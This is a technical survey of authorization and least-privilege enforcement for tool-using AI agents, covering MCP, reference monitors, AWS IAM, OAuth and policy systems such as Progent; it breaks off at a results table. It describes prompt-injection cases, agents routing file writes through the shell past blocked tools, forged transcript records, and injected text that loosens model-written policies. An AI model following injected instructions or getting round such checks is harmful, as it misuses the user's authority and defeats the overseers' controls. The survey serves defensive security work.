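# Least-Privilege Authorization for AI Agents at the Tool and Network Layer

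## What it means to authorize an agent's actions from outside

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop so that it can call tools and act on what they return. The tools might search a mailbox, edit a file, query a database or pay an invoice. Authorization determines which of those actions are allowed. This is fairly manageable for ordinary software, because a programmer wrote the calls in advance and an administrator can grant the permissions they need. An agent chooses its calls while it runs, partly based on text that strangers wrote. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that two routes to the same goal can touch different data and services, and that permission for one route does not necessarily cover the other.

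One family of approaches moves the authorization decision out of the model, and out of the process that runs it, to a server between the agent and its tools or to the network itself. If a component that the agent cannot alter refuses a request, the agent's reason for making it matters much less. The aim is least privilege, a long-standing security rule that a principal (the person, service or agent on whose authority a request goes out) should have only the permissions its task requires. Organizations already use identity and access management (IAM) systems to establish who is making a request and what they may do. Outside enforcement for agents is largely an attempt to extend these systems.

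### How one tool call travels

A language model only produces text. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works* in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools. It sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and an argument schema. The model replies with either a final answer or a structured request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, appends the output to the conversation and sends the full conversation back. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

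*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The model emitted only a line of JSON, which called a tool named `shell` with the command `cat README.md`. The harness ran the command with whatever rights the harness had, then put the file's contents into the next prompt.

Many tools run in separate programs, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for reaching them. MCP's *Architecture overview* describes a host (the AI application) that creates one client for each server it connects to. A server may run on the same machine and exchange messages over standard input and output, or run remotely and take HTTP requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024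 and February 2026.

Two MCP requests matter most here. With `tools/list` the client asks a server what it offers, and the server returns names, descriptions and argument schemas. With `tools/call` the client asks the server to run one of them. Take a task that Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, use as an illustration. A developer types "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", GitLab being a site where teams keep code and track bugs as numbered issues. If some MCP server offered a tool named `add_comment`, the client's request would look roughly like this, leaving out some required metadata:

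```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "add_comment",
    "arguments": { "issue": 745, "text": "We're done." }
  }
}
```

The MCP server turns this into a request to GitLab, attaches a token that GitLab accepts, and passes the reply back to the harness, which shows it to the model as text. The call passes from model to harness to tool server to service, and it could be checked at any of those handovers. The protocol's July 2026 version makes one of these checks easier by requiring HTTP requests to carry the method and the tool name in headers as well as in the body. According to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), this lets a gateway route and authorize calls on the headers directly.

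A server has to check authorization when a tool call arrives, even if it has already limited the list of tools it shows the caller. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's granted permissions cover, but a client can still send `tools/call` with the name of a tool that was never on its list. The specification requires servers to "implement proper access controls" and leaves the content of those controls to whoever builds the server.

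### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes an agent's identity, and authorization determines whether that identity may do what it asks to do. Surapani and colleagues separate the two because they fail differently. An agent can prove its identity with a valid token and still lack permission to comment on issue 745. HTTP has a different status code for each failure, and *Authorization* (2026), from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), uses both. A server returns 401 when the token is missing or invalid, and 403 when the token is valid but its scope, the set of permissions written into it, is too small. (Confusingly, the 401 code is officially named "Unauthorized".) Authorization in this sense is optional in MCP.

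An authorization decision determines whether a principal may perform an action on a resource under given conditions. For the GitLab task, the principal is the agent acting for one named developer, the action is adding a comment, and the resource is issue 745. The conditions might be that the task is still open and that the agent has not already commented. Christodorescu and colleagues give the matching least-privilege policy, which lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box but touch nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. This rule is easy to write once the task is known, but nobody knows the task until the developer types it, and a follow-up such as "summarize issue 745 for me" needs a different rule.

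The principal is often the least clear of the four parts. One call may involve a user, the company that deployed the agent, a main agent, a sub-agent it started, and the service at the end. Surapani and colleagues treat these as a chain, because a user can ask for something that the company forbids, and a company can expose a tool that a given user has no right to use. Microsoft reported in July 2026 guidance that teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's delegated permissions, or a mixture of the two. During an incident, the logs then show which tool ran, but nobody can establish who authorized it.

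Access-control practice also distinguishes a policy decision point, which evaluates the rule, from an enforcement point, which a request must pass through and which can block it. They may be one program or run on separate machines. The model proposes a call, which the decision point takes as input, but it neither evaluates the rule nor enforces the decision.

### Three ways for a call to go wrong

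Sometimes the agent makes a mistake without any attack. It might comment on issue 754 by mistake, or take "we're done" as permission to close the issue and delete the branch.

Sometimes prompt injection misleads the agent, meaning that the model follows instructions in the material it reads as if the user had written them. Suppose a stranger has left a comment on issue 745 telling AI assistants to paste the project's private settings into a public reply. The harness feeds that comment to the model in the same stream as the developer's instruction, and the model has no dependable way to separate the two. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that filtering is hard because a useful agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds while working, such as those in tool documentation. Their eleven case studies of real attacks include leaks of secrets from the coding agents Devin and Claude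 Code, and they stress that the attackers did not need sophisticated technical tools.

Long before language models, security people called a program a confused deputy when someone without its legitimate authority led it into using that authority. Here, the agent can read private settings that the stranger cannot. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a way around authorization, not purely as a weakness in the model. I think that classification is right for present purposes because it directs attention to what the agent was able to do.

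The worst case is a compromised process, in which an attacker's code runs inside the harness, perhaps through a malicious plugin or software package. The attacker can then tamper with the process's checks, memory and stored keys, and can send requests without involving a model. *Agenra* (2026) shows how sharply this case differs from prompt injection. It describes a monitor that checks tool calls using a core with machine-checked proofs, and it aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent deliberately proposes them. But the monitor shares a Python process with the agent's interface, and the paper states that this boundary does not isolate arbitrary Python code. The proofs therefore do not protect against an attacker who can rewrite the objects around the core.

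### Where a check can sit

There are five usual places for a check, and different information arrives at each.

| Place | What reaches the check | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Nothing; the rule is more text for the model | Everything |
| The harness | The proposed call and the conversation behind it | What a program does after the harness starts it |
| A tool gateway | Tool name, arguments, the caller's token | Shell commands and direct network connections |
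| The operating system or network | Files opened, processes started, hosts contacted; message contents if a proxy decrypts them | The user's task, and often the meaning of the operation |
| The service | The account, the exact object and its current state | The task, and often the person behind the token |

A rule in the prompt hardly counts as a check. Codex CLI, for instance, inserts a message that describes which folders are writable and when to ask the user for permission. This message may well improve the agent's behaviour, but it cannot block an action. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures agents against the classical criteria for a reference monitor, a checking component that nobody can bypass or tamper with and that is simple enough to verify. Prompt rules meet none of these three criteria. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a model correctly denies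 access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails.

The harness has the most context because the whole conversation passes through it, but its checks can miss some actions. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that access checks were built into individual tools, so a file write that the file tool blocked went through the shell instead.

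A tool gateway is a separate server that receives each tool call, compares it with policy and forwards it only if the policy allows. It works with meaningful units such as `add_comment` and 745. *Kairos* (2026) objects that monitors at this level cover only the actions an agent declares, and places its own monitor on the host, where every input and output passes. This closes the gap, but a rule such as "one comment on one issue" is hard to express in terms of disk writes or network packets. Agents that operate a web browser show the problem most clearly, because a policy can't identify an operation from the screen coordinates of a click. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, which instead checks the browser's HTTP requests, where the operation is named regardless of what the agent clicked.

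The service itself is the best place to check the current state of its objects, such as whether issue 745 exists, who may write to it and whether somebody locked it a minute ago. Microsoft advises that every downstream service re-check roles and scope on each call and not trust the software that sent it. But the service usually lacks information about the agent's task. A scope such as `email.send`, an example from Surapani and colleagues, does not name a recipient, and a GitLab token with permission to comment on issue 745 will normally work on issue 746 too. No single position has all the information needed for a good decision, so serious designs tend to use several.

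### Four conditions for doing without the agent's cooperation

A limit holds without the agent's cooperation if it would still hold when an attacker writes everything the agent sends. That takes four things:

1. Every route to the resource passes through the check.
2. The agent holds no credential that works elsewhere.
3. The decision does not rest on facts that the agent can invent.
4. If the check fails for any reason, the request does not go through.

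It is easy to leave a route uncovered without noticing. The sandbox that Bolin describes confines only Codex's own shell tool, and tools from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have to supply their own guardrails. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, usually finishing before the reply reaches the application, so a gateway in the customer's network has no tool call to intercept. An agent can also find a gap without an attacker directing it. The MCP specification recommends that clients show tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This is sensible design, but an agent that has simply made a mistake may respond to a refusal by trying another tool.

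Credentials matter because a key can let its holder bypass the gateway. A static API key is a bearer secret, so whoever has it can use it, and the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised process. If the harness holds a GitLab token, an attacker inside the harness can copy it and call GitLab from another machine, where the gateway's policy does not apply. Model Context Protocol limits this risk for remote servers by requiring each server to reject tokens not issued for it. Local servers that communicate over standard input and output instead take their credentials from the environment, where the harness that launched the servers can often read them. The stricter arrangement keeps the real credential with an intermediary. In SUDP, a design described by Zhou and Zhang, a custodian holds the secrets, validates the user's approval of a specific operation and then performs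 that operation itself. An agent may still carry a token, provided that only the enforcement point accepts it.

The condition about facts doesn't rule out using the arguments of a call, even though the agent writes them. If the request names issue 745, the policy can judge 745, because that is where the comment will land. But the policy shouldn't treat an argument as evidence, as with a field claiming that a manager has approved. The client's name and version in MCP have the same problem, because the client fills them in itself. Li and colleagues found worse examples in the three coding agents they tested. All three accepted a time that a tool returned and loaded a forged transcript record as though the user had written it, and a permission monitor that was itself a model received text under the agent's control. Better evidence comes from a signed token, the service's own records or the enforcement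 point's clock. Somebody still has to keep these sources reliable, since, as *Agenra* notes, a compromised directory can return the wrong address while the monitor follows its rule correctly.

The last condition covers routine failures, such as a policy server that times out, arguments that the gateway cannot parse, or an expired token. It also covers requests that no rule mentions. The usual principle there is default deny, which means the enforcement point refuses any request that no policy allows. The drawback is that an outage of the check stops every agent that depends on it. The agent should also be told of the refusal, as *Kairos* argues, or it will continue as if the action had taken place.

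In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), though, a server that refuses a request with a 403 response can list the missing scopes, and the specification recommends that a client acting for a user respond by requesting a token with more scopes. The limit still holds if the user, or a policy on a server the agent does not control, decides whether to approve that request. If the harness can approve it on the user's behalf, a compromised harness can expand its own permissions.

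## Scoped keys and cloud IAM before agents, 1972–2022

The idea of a limit that holds without the caller's cooperation is much older than language models. The US Air Force needed such a limit in 1972 because it wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel of security specialists, who assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account and the ability to run arbitrary programs. Locked doors and encrypted lines do not stop such a user, so the defence has to be in whatever controls the programs as they run.

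### A check on every reference

The panel favoured a design called the reference monitor. Whenever a program refers to data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the reference against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson pictures the list as a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object, and rights such as read, write or execute in the cells. The hardware and software that make this check must be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

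GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, met none of these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a limited reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a device, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off. If the operating system itself counts as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several penetration exercises had already got through it. The coding agents whose shell carried out a write that the file tool had blocked share a flaw with GCOS III, which is that one route bypasses the check.

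Anderson thought existing hardware might be enough for a narrower kind of system, in which users could only send queries to a database and a monitor checked every reference to the data, provided that nobody could use the query system for general programming. He still worried about trap doors that the system's own builders might leave. The distinction applies well to agents. An agent with three narrow tools is close to Anderson's query user, while an agent with a shell can do general programming.

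He also put little weight on penetration tests as evidence of safety. A break-in reveals a flaw, but a failed attempt doesn't show whether the system is secure. At the time, no known team had failed to break in.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Three of them matter most for agents.

The first is least privilege, which they apply to programs as well as users. It limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

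Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, since permissions may have changed since then.

The argument for fail-safe defaults, now called default deny, is that they make mistakes easier to notice. A legitimate user who is wrongly refused access will complain, but if a designer forgets to forbid something, nobody may notice until an attacker does. Saltzer and Schroeder trace the idea to 1965 and credit it to E. Glaser, who later chaired Anderson's panel.

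The same paper describes an early mechanism similar to the tool gateway. Suppose the owner of a salary file wants others to see the average but no individual salary. The owner cannot set this rule with ordinary read and write permissions, but can put the file inside a "protected subsystem", a set of programs that have sole access to the data and that outsiders can call only through fixed entry points. One entry point returns the average. A tool such as `add_comment` works similarly, as long as the caller has no other way to reach the data behind it.

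### The compiler with two masters

Least privilege doesn't settle every question about authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in the SYSX directory, so the staff gave the compiler a licence to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory, so the compiler could write to that file too.

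The compiler also let users choose a file to receive debugging output. One user typed the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Every obvious fix has a problem. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but some users had a right to write there, and the code was older than the directory's name. It could carry a list of sensitive files, but somebody would have to revise the compiler for each new one. Hardy points out that the code was correct when first written and became wrong when the staff added the licence.

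He traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its licence and its user, and no way to specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and proves that the holder may use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would hand over another for the debugging output instead of typing its name. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not hand over a capability for it. An access control list, by contrast, is attached to the object and records who may use it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

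### How AWS decides on a request

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows what these principles look like in a large commercial system. Its IAM policies are JSON documents made of statements, each of which allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under conditions. Several kinds of policy can bear on one request:

- An identity-based policy belongs to a user or a role and grants permissions. A role is an identity that other principals can take on for a while.
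- A resource-based policy belongs to the resource, such as a storage bucket, and names the principals that may or may not use it.
- A permissions boundary belongs to a user or role and sets the most that its identity-based policies can grant. It grants nothing by itself.
- A session policy comes with the request for a temporary session and narrows that session only.
- Organization-wide policies set limits on all the principals in an account (service control policies) or on its resources (resource control policies, a recent addition).

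Once AWS has authenticated the principal, it combines these policies in a fixed order. For a request within one account, AWS (2025) gives the order roughly as follows:

1. Start from refusal. AWS calls this an implicit deny, and only the account's root user is exempt.
2. Search every applicable policy for a statement that denies the request. A single match is an explicit deny, which ends the matter whatever the other policies allow.
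3. Refuse unless the organization-wide policies, if there are any, allow the action.
4. Look at the resource-based policy. An Allow here can settle the request immediately, depending on which principal it names.
5. Refuse unless an identity-based policy allows the action.
6. Refuse unless the permissions boundary, if there is one, allows it.
7. Refuse unless the session policy, if there is one, allows it.

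An implicit deny is only the absence of permission, so a grant elsewhere can sometimes override it, but no grant can override an explicit deny.

Session policies depend on temporary credentials. To create a role, an administrator writes a trust policy, which determines who may use the role, and a permissions policy, which determines what the role can do. A permitted caller then uses the AssumeRole operation to get credentials that last from 15 minutes to 12 hours. While using the role, the caller has the role's permissions instead of its own. The caller can pass session policies in the same operation, but AWS's *AssumeRole* caps their plain text at 2,048 characters, which is enough for a few statements but not for a long list of individual files.

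### Three policies that leave one permission

AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* has an example with a storage bucket named `productionapp`. Adding a permissions boundary to the example and slightly changing its session policy shows how all three layers work.

Suppose a company runs a reporting program under a role. The role's identity-based policy allows the program to list the bucket and to get, put and delete the objects in it. The security team has given all reporting roles a boundary that allows listing and getting objects in any bucket, plus every action in CloudWatch, the AWS monitoring service. For tonight's run, the scheduler opens a session with this policy:

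```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::productionapp/*"
  }]
}
```

The program can use only what appears in all three:

| Action | Identity policy | Boundary | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the bucket | Allows | Allows | Silent | Refused |
| Get an object | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
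| Put an object | Allows | Silent | Allows | Refused |
| Delete an object | Allows | Silent | Silent | Refused |
| Read CloudWatch metrics | Silent | Allows | Silent | Refused |

The session can only read objects in `productionapp`. The scheduler also asked for write permission but did not get it, because a session policy can remove permissions but never add them. The scheduler can therefore narrow a broad role for one run without creating a new role, and a mistake in the session policy cannot grant more than the role already had.

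### When the bucket has its own policy

A resource-based policy can change this result in either direction. If the bucket's policy denies `s3:GetObject` to everyone, the program can do nothing. The effect of a grant depends on how the bucket's policy names the program.

Suppose the bucket's policy allows deletion. If it names the role, the program still cannot delete, because neither the boundary nor the session policy allows deletion. If it names the program's particular session, the program can delete, even though the other policies don't mention deletion. An administrator can also put a wildcard where the principal's name goes and identify the role in a condition. AWS does not apply the boundary or the session policy to such a grant, even though it looks like another way to name the role.

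The rules for a role session in one account fit in a line of set notation. Let I, B and S be the permissions that the identity-based policies, the boundary and the session policy allow. Let R₁ be what a resource-based policy grants to the role by name, R₂ what it grants directly to the session or through the wildcard form, and D everything that any policy explicitly denies. Leaving organization-wide policies aside, the session can use

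```text
( ((I ∪ R₁) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ R₂ ) \ D
```

The boundary is not an absolute ceiling, because R₂ sits outside the intersection with B and S. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of an ordinary user, Nikhil, whose boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs and does not mention Secrets Manager, the service that stores passwords and keys. A policy on the logs bucket that grants him access has no effect, but a policy on a stored secret that grants him access lets him read it.

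AWS now recommends the same boundaries for agents. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* describes a boundary as a maximum "that can't be exceeded even if the agent's policies are modified". That is right about the policies attached to the agent's role, but too strong if someone can also edit the policy on a bucket or a secret. An explicit deny in the boundary is the safer way to protect anything an agent must never reach.

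Boundaries also make it safer for an administrator to delegate. In another AWS example, María lets Zhang create users only if he attaches a boundary that she wrote. When Zhang forgets to attach it, AWS refuses his request. AWS notes that Zhang can still create a user with access to storage that he cannot reach himself, so María is trusting him with that storage. An agent that sets up cloud infrastructure is in the same position as Zhang if it can create identities.

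### Keys, scopes and kinds of rule

Most web services offer a simpler alternative to IAM called an API key, a long random string that a program sends with each request. Without scopes, anyone who has the key can do whatever the account can do. A scoped key is limited to a list of permitted operations, and sometimes of permitted resources. For example, a shop could give its reporting script a key that can read invoices but not issue refunds, and the payment service would check the list on each request. Someone chooses the scopes once, usually before knowing exactly what the script will need, and the key may then work for years.

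OAuth 2.0, which became a standard in 2012, lets a user authorize an application to act on an account held elsewhere. Before OAuth, the user often had to give the application a password. With OAuth, the application sends the user to an authorization server with a list of the scopes it requests. The user signs in there and approves the list, and the application receives an access token limited to those scopes. As with the intersections in IAM, the application can do only what both the scopes and the user's own permissions allow.

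Each service decides what its scopes mean, and most scopes, like `email.send`, name a type of action but not an object. Many services also write the scopes into the token and accept it until it expires, even if the user has since withdrawn consent. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered results applies here. Later OAuth extensions, including token exchange and proof-of-possession tokens, fill some of the gaps. Token exchange lets a service swap one token for a narrower one, and a thief cannot use a proof-of-possession token without the matching private key.

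Keys and scopes limit the software. Organizations also need rules about who may do what, and these come in three common forms. Surapani and colleagues define role-based access control as assigning permissions to roles, and attribute-based access control as evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the action and the environment. Relationship-based access control follows the links between people and things. Take the permission to comment on GitLab issue 745:

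- With roles, anyone who has the "developer" role may comment.
- With attributes, anyone in the engineering department may comment if the issue isn't confidential and the request comes from an approved network.
- With relationships, anyone who belongs to a team that owns the project containing the issue may comment.

Roles are easy to review but coarse. Attributes are more precise, but somebody has to keep them accurate, and a wrong department or a missing confidentiality label produces a wrong decision. Relationships fit the way people share files and projects, but they make it harder to see who has access. Saltzer and Schroeder had already described this difficulty. Checking the current access of a user named O'Hara doesn't establish whether O'Hara could ever reach file X, because O'Hara might be able to change the file's permissions, or change who may change them.

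Real systems mix the three. AWS roles can have conditions on attributes such as the time of day, the region, the source network or a tag on the resource. Cedar, a policy language that some tool gateways now use, can express all three kinds of rule.

### From the network to the request

Companies long relied on a different boundary, the edge of the office network. A firewall kept outsiders out, remote employees connected through a virtual private network, and many internal applications trusted anyone who could reach them. Anderson had warned in 1972 that networked computers generally accepted each other's messages as valid on questionable grounds, and that a malicious user who controlled one machine could compromise the whole network.

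Google described its alternative, BeyondCorp, in 2014. BeyondCorp gives no special trust to the office network, so an employee in a Google building and one in a café reach the company's internal applications through the same access proxy. The system decides whether to allow each request, instead of deciding access when someone joins the network. It considers who the user is and what it knows about the device, such as whether the company manages it and whether its software is up to date. Applications with more sensitive data can require a higher level of trust.

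An egress proxy for agents applies a similar check to outgoing traffic, but checking identity is less effective there. If an agent runs on an employee's managed laptop and uses the employee's signed-in browser, its requests come from the right user and an approved device. BeyondCorp's two main signals would not distinguish a comment the employee wrote from one that a stranger's text led the agent to write.

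### What the designers assumed about the caller

Anderson's assumption of a malicious user is still useful for agents. A monitor that can contain someone running hostile programs can also contain a manipulated agent, provided every request goes through it. Writing the list of permissions that the monitor enforces is harder, because somebody has to decide in advance what the caller should be able to do. The people who wrote these lists for cloud services and web applications usually expected the caller to be either fixed code or a person.

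An administrator can learn which permissions fixed code needs by reading the program or watching it run. AWS recommends building an agent's policy in a similar way, from logs of the calls the agent has made. This works well for a billing script, whose calls will probably be similar from month to month. An agent may make different calls to reach the same goal, so a policy based on its history can block legitimate work while keeping a permission it needed once for an unusual task. AWS warns against the likely response, which is to add permissions after each access error without investigating and never remove them.

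Fixed code also determined which authority a program used for which purpose. Hardy's capabilities work because the compiler's programmers decided that statistics go to one file and debugging output to another. In an agent, the model makes that choice at run time. An agent might properly hold one capability to read a project's private settings and another to post on issue 745, and a stranger's comment could still lead it to copy the settings into a reply. Capabilities prevent the stranger from naming a file that neither party may use, but they do not prevent the agent from combining two permissions it legitimately has.

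OAuth's consent screen relies on the user understanding roughly what the application will do, which is reasonable for a calendar app. With an agent, the user's consent covers whatever the model later decides to do within the scopes. Surapani and colleagues observe that conventional applications tie authorization to an authenticated user, a route, an object or a transaction. In an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents and model-generated arguments can all come between the user's request and the final action.

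Finally, broad permissions were safer than they looked because people are slow. A clerk who may open any customer record will open a few dozen in a day, and copying thousands would take so long that a colleague might notice. AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents. An agent making one call per second could read 900 records in 15 minutes, and each call could pass every step of the IAM evaluation because no step counts what the session has already read. Surapani and colleagues list limiting this kind of accumulation among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

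## Instructions in the prompt and checks inside the agent process, 2023–2026

Early tool-calling agents usually had more permission than their tasks needed, because the quickest way to connect an agent to a service was to give it a key the developer already had. The harness read the key from an environment variable, and any code in the harness could then use it. A developer's GitLab token often carries most of their permissions, so an agent that only had to comment on an issue might also be able to rewrite the repository.

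Security researchers call this ambient authority because a program gets its permission from where it runs, without having to justify each request. Surapani and colleagues cite work by Goel that lists ambient authority and over-privileged tools among recurring risks for agents. They also cite Bühler and colleagues, who found that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to the host machine. Christodorescu and colleagues classify the leaks of secrets from Devin and an attack on the coding tool Cursor as failures of least privilege.

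### Rules written for the model

Developers left the agent's access token with broad permissions and limited its job in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends before the user's request. A typical instruction might be to comment on issues and never change project settings. If the token permits changes to settings, the restriction depends entirely on the model following that instruction.

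Developers also used prompts to defend against injection. AgentDojo, a 2024 test suite with simulated assistants for banking, Slack, travel and office work, includes two such defences. One repeats the user's request after every tool result, and the other puts markers around tool results and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) found that agents with either defence still did their normal work well, but many attacks still succeeded. A classifier that looked for injected text let fewer attacks through, but it stopped the whole task whenever it raised an alarm.

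Christodorescu and colleagues explain the weakness of prompt rules using the concept of a trusted computing base, the parts of a system that its security depends on and that an attacker must not be able to influence. One example is a processor's no-execute bit, which always stops the processor from running data as code. A prompt rule makes the model part of this base, even though the model's behaviour depends on its input and an attacker may write some of that input. They think a provable defence that relies on such a base may be impossible.

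### Checks written into the harness

Ordinary code enforces a rule more reliably than a prompt does. Harness developers added lists of allowed commands, limits on which folders the agent could change, and pauses for the user to approve an action. Such a check returns the same result for the same call, regardless of what led the model to make it.

A check inside the agent process can still miss some actions, such as the file writes that went through the shell in Li and colleagues' tests. An attacker may also be able to tamper with the check itself. Christodorescu and colleagues list failed tamper resistance as a factor in an attack on the coding agent Amp that let the attacker run arbitrary commands.

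Progent, which Shi and colleagues released in April 2025, replaced scattered checks with a small policy language. Each policy names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. It also has a priority and a fallback for blocked calls. For the GitLab task, two policies of equal priority might look like this in simplified notation:

```text
forbid add_comment when { text match "password" }
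allow  add_comment when { issue == 745 }
```

Progent then handles each call as follows:

1. Select the policies for the tool in question.
2. Put higher priorities first, and forbid before allow where priorities are equal.
3. Apply the first policy whose conditions the arguments satisfy.
4. Refuse the call if no policy matches.

Progent allows the comment "We're done." on issue 745. It refuses the same comment on issue 746 and a call to `close_issue` because neither matches a policy. A comment on issue 745 that contains the word "password" matches both policies, and the forbid policy takes precedence. Progent's analyser would warn the developer about this pair because a single call can match both. The analyser uses Z3, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions.

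The condition `issue == 745` is stronger than the check for the word "password", because it blocks comments on every other issue, while an agent can leak a secret without using that word. In the earlier example, the stranger's injected comment was on issue 745 itself, so these policies would still let the agent paste private settings there.

By default, Progent returns a refusal to the model as text, with the reason and a suggestion to try other tools or arguments. The developer can instead have it stop the agent or ask the user.

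### Policies that a model writes

Some policies hold for every task. A hospital's records assistant never needs to delete the database, so a developer can forbid that once. Other policies, such as "only issue 745", change with every request, and few users would write them by hand. Shi and colleagues therefore had a language model write the task-specific policies from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent read any outside content.

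The initial policies are sometimes too loose or too tight. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks a banking agent to send money to Apple based on past transactions but doesn't give an account number. The agent finds the number with the `get_recipient` tool, and a good policy should then limit `send_money` to that account. In another task, a Slack agent collecting employees' hobbies finds a link to one employee's blog and needs permission to open it.

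Progent updates its policies in two steps. A model first decides, without seeing the tool's result, whether a tool call might justify an update. If so, a second model call reads the result and rewrites the policies. Text from outside can therefore influence the policies meant to limit its effects. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an update may relax the restrictions when a tool result contains an attacker's instructions. It notes that writing policies by hand is also error-prone.

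In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, ran the agent and wrote the task-specific policies. Shi and colleagues added a general rule that allowed commonly used read-only tools. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 41.2% of the time without a defence and 2.2% with Progent, and the agents completed about as many of their normal tasks with Progent as without it. Most of the improvement came from the initial policies, which cut the attack success rate to 3.8% without any updates.

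On the ASB benchmark, where an attacker can also add a malicious tool to the agent's list, model-written policies cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 7.3%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written policies that allowed only trusted tools reduced the rate to zero. A hand-written ban on database deletion also stopped every attack on a health-records agent whose knowledge base contained planted instructions. When the ban blocked its code, the agent could often rewrite it and finish the original task.

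Updates made the agents more useful, but they also gave attackers a new target. They raised the Slack agent's success on normal tasks from 61.9% to 90.5% and cut the success rate of attacks on the banking agent from 9.7% to 2.8%. When Shi and colleagues added a sentence to the injected text reminding the updater to permit the necessary tools, the success rate of attacks on the banking agent rose to 12.5%, although the highest combined rate across all four AgentDojo agents was 4.0%. When smaller or weaker models wrote the updates, attack success rates rose substantially for little gain in usefulness.

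The policy check itself took about 2 milliseconds per task, but writing and updating the policies lengthened the average task from 4.5 to 13.25 seconds.

These percentages reflect the models and attacks of their time. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent, only 7.2% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded even without Progent. Developers' handwritten bans have stayed useful longer, because a rule that forbids `DeleteDB` blocks that call from any model, as long as the system checks the call against the rule.

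In the original design, Progent's code runs inside the agent's program. The developer passes the agent's tools through a wrapper function, and the integration takes about ten lines of code. The model cannot edit the wrapper, but other code in the process can. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the text the agent reads, and perhaps a tool, but cannot modify the agent's internals. A later version of the paper adds a proxy mode, in which a separate program receives the agent's traffic to the model and to MCP servers.

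### A list in the prompt against a filter outside it

In *Prompts Don't Protect* (May 2026), Uppala tested a prompt rule and an outside check on the same tasks, using 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each tool had a tag for its domain, such as payments, analytics or identity. Each agent had a signed token that stated its role, and a proxy between the agents and the tools checked a policy file for the tags that role could use.

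The proxy returns only the tools with permitted tags when the agent sends `tools/list`, and it checks the tag again on each `tools/call`.

Uppala wrote 200 tasks that would tempt an agent in one domain to use a tool from another, with 50 in each of four groups:

- Direct requests name the forbidden operation, such as charging a customer's card.
- Indirect requests only imply it. For example, an audit has found users who should not have access, and the agent should "revoke it".
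- Role escalation claims special authority.
- Multi-step requests begin with a permitted action and add a forbidden one.

Three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the tool list contained between 71 and 182 tools from both domains, with no guidance about which ones the model could use. In the second, the list was the same, but a system prompt named every permitted tool and forbade all others, however the user framed the task. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list. The percentages below are the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool, with 95% confidence intervals for the prompt condition.

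| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
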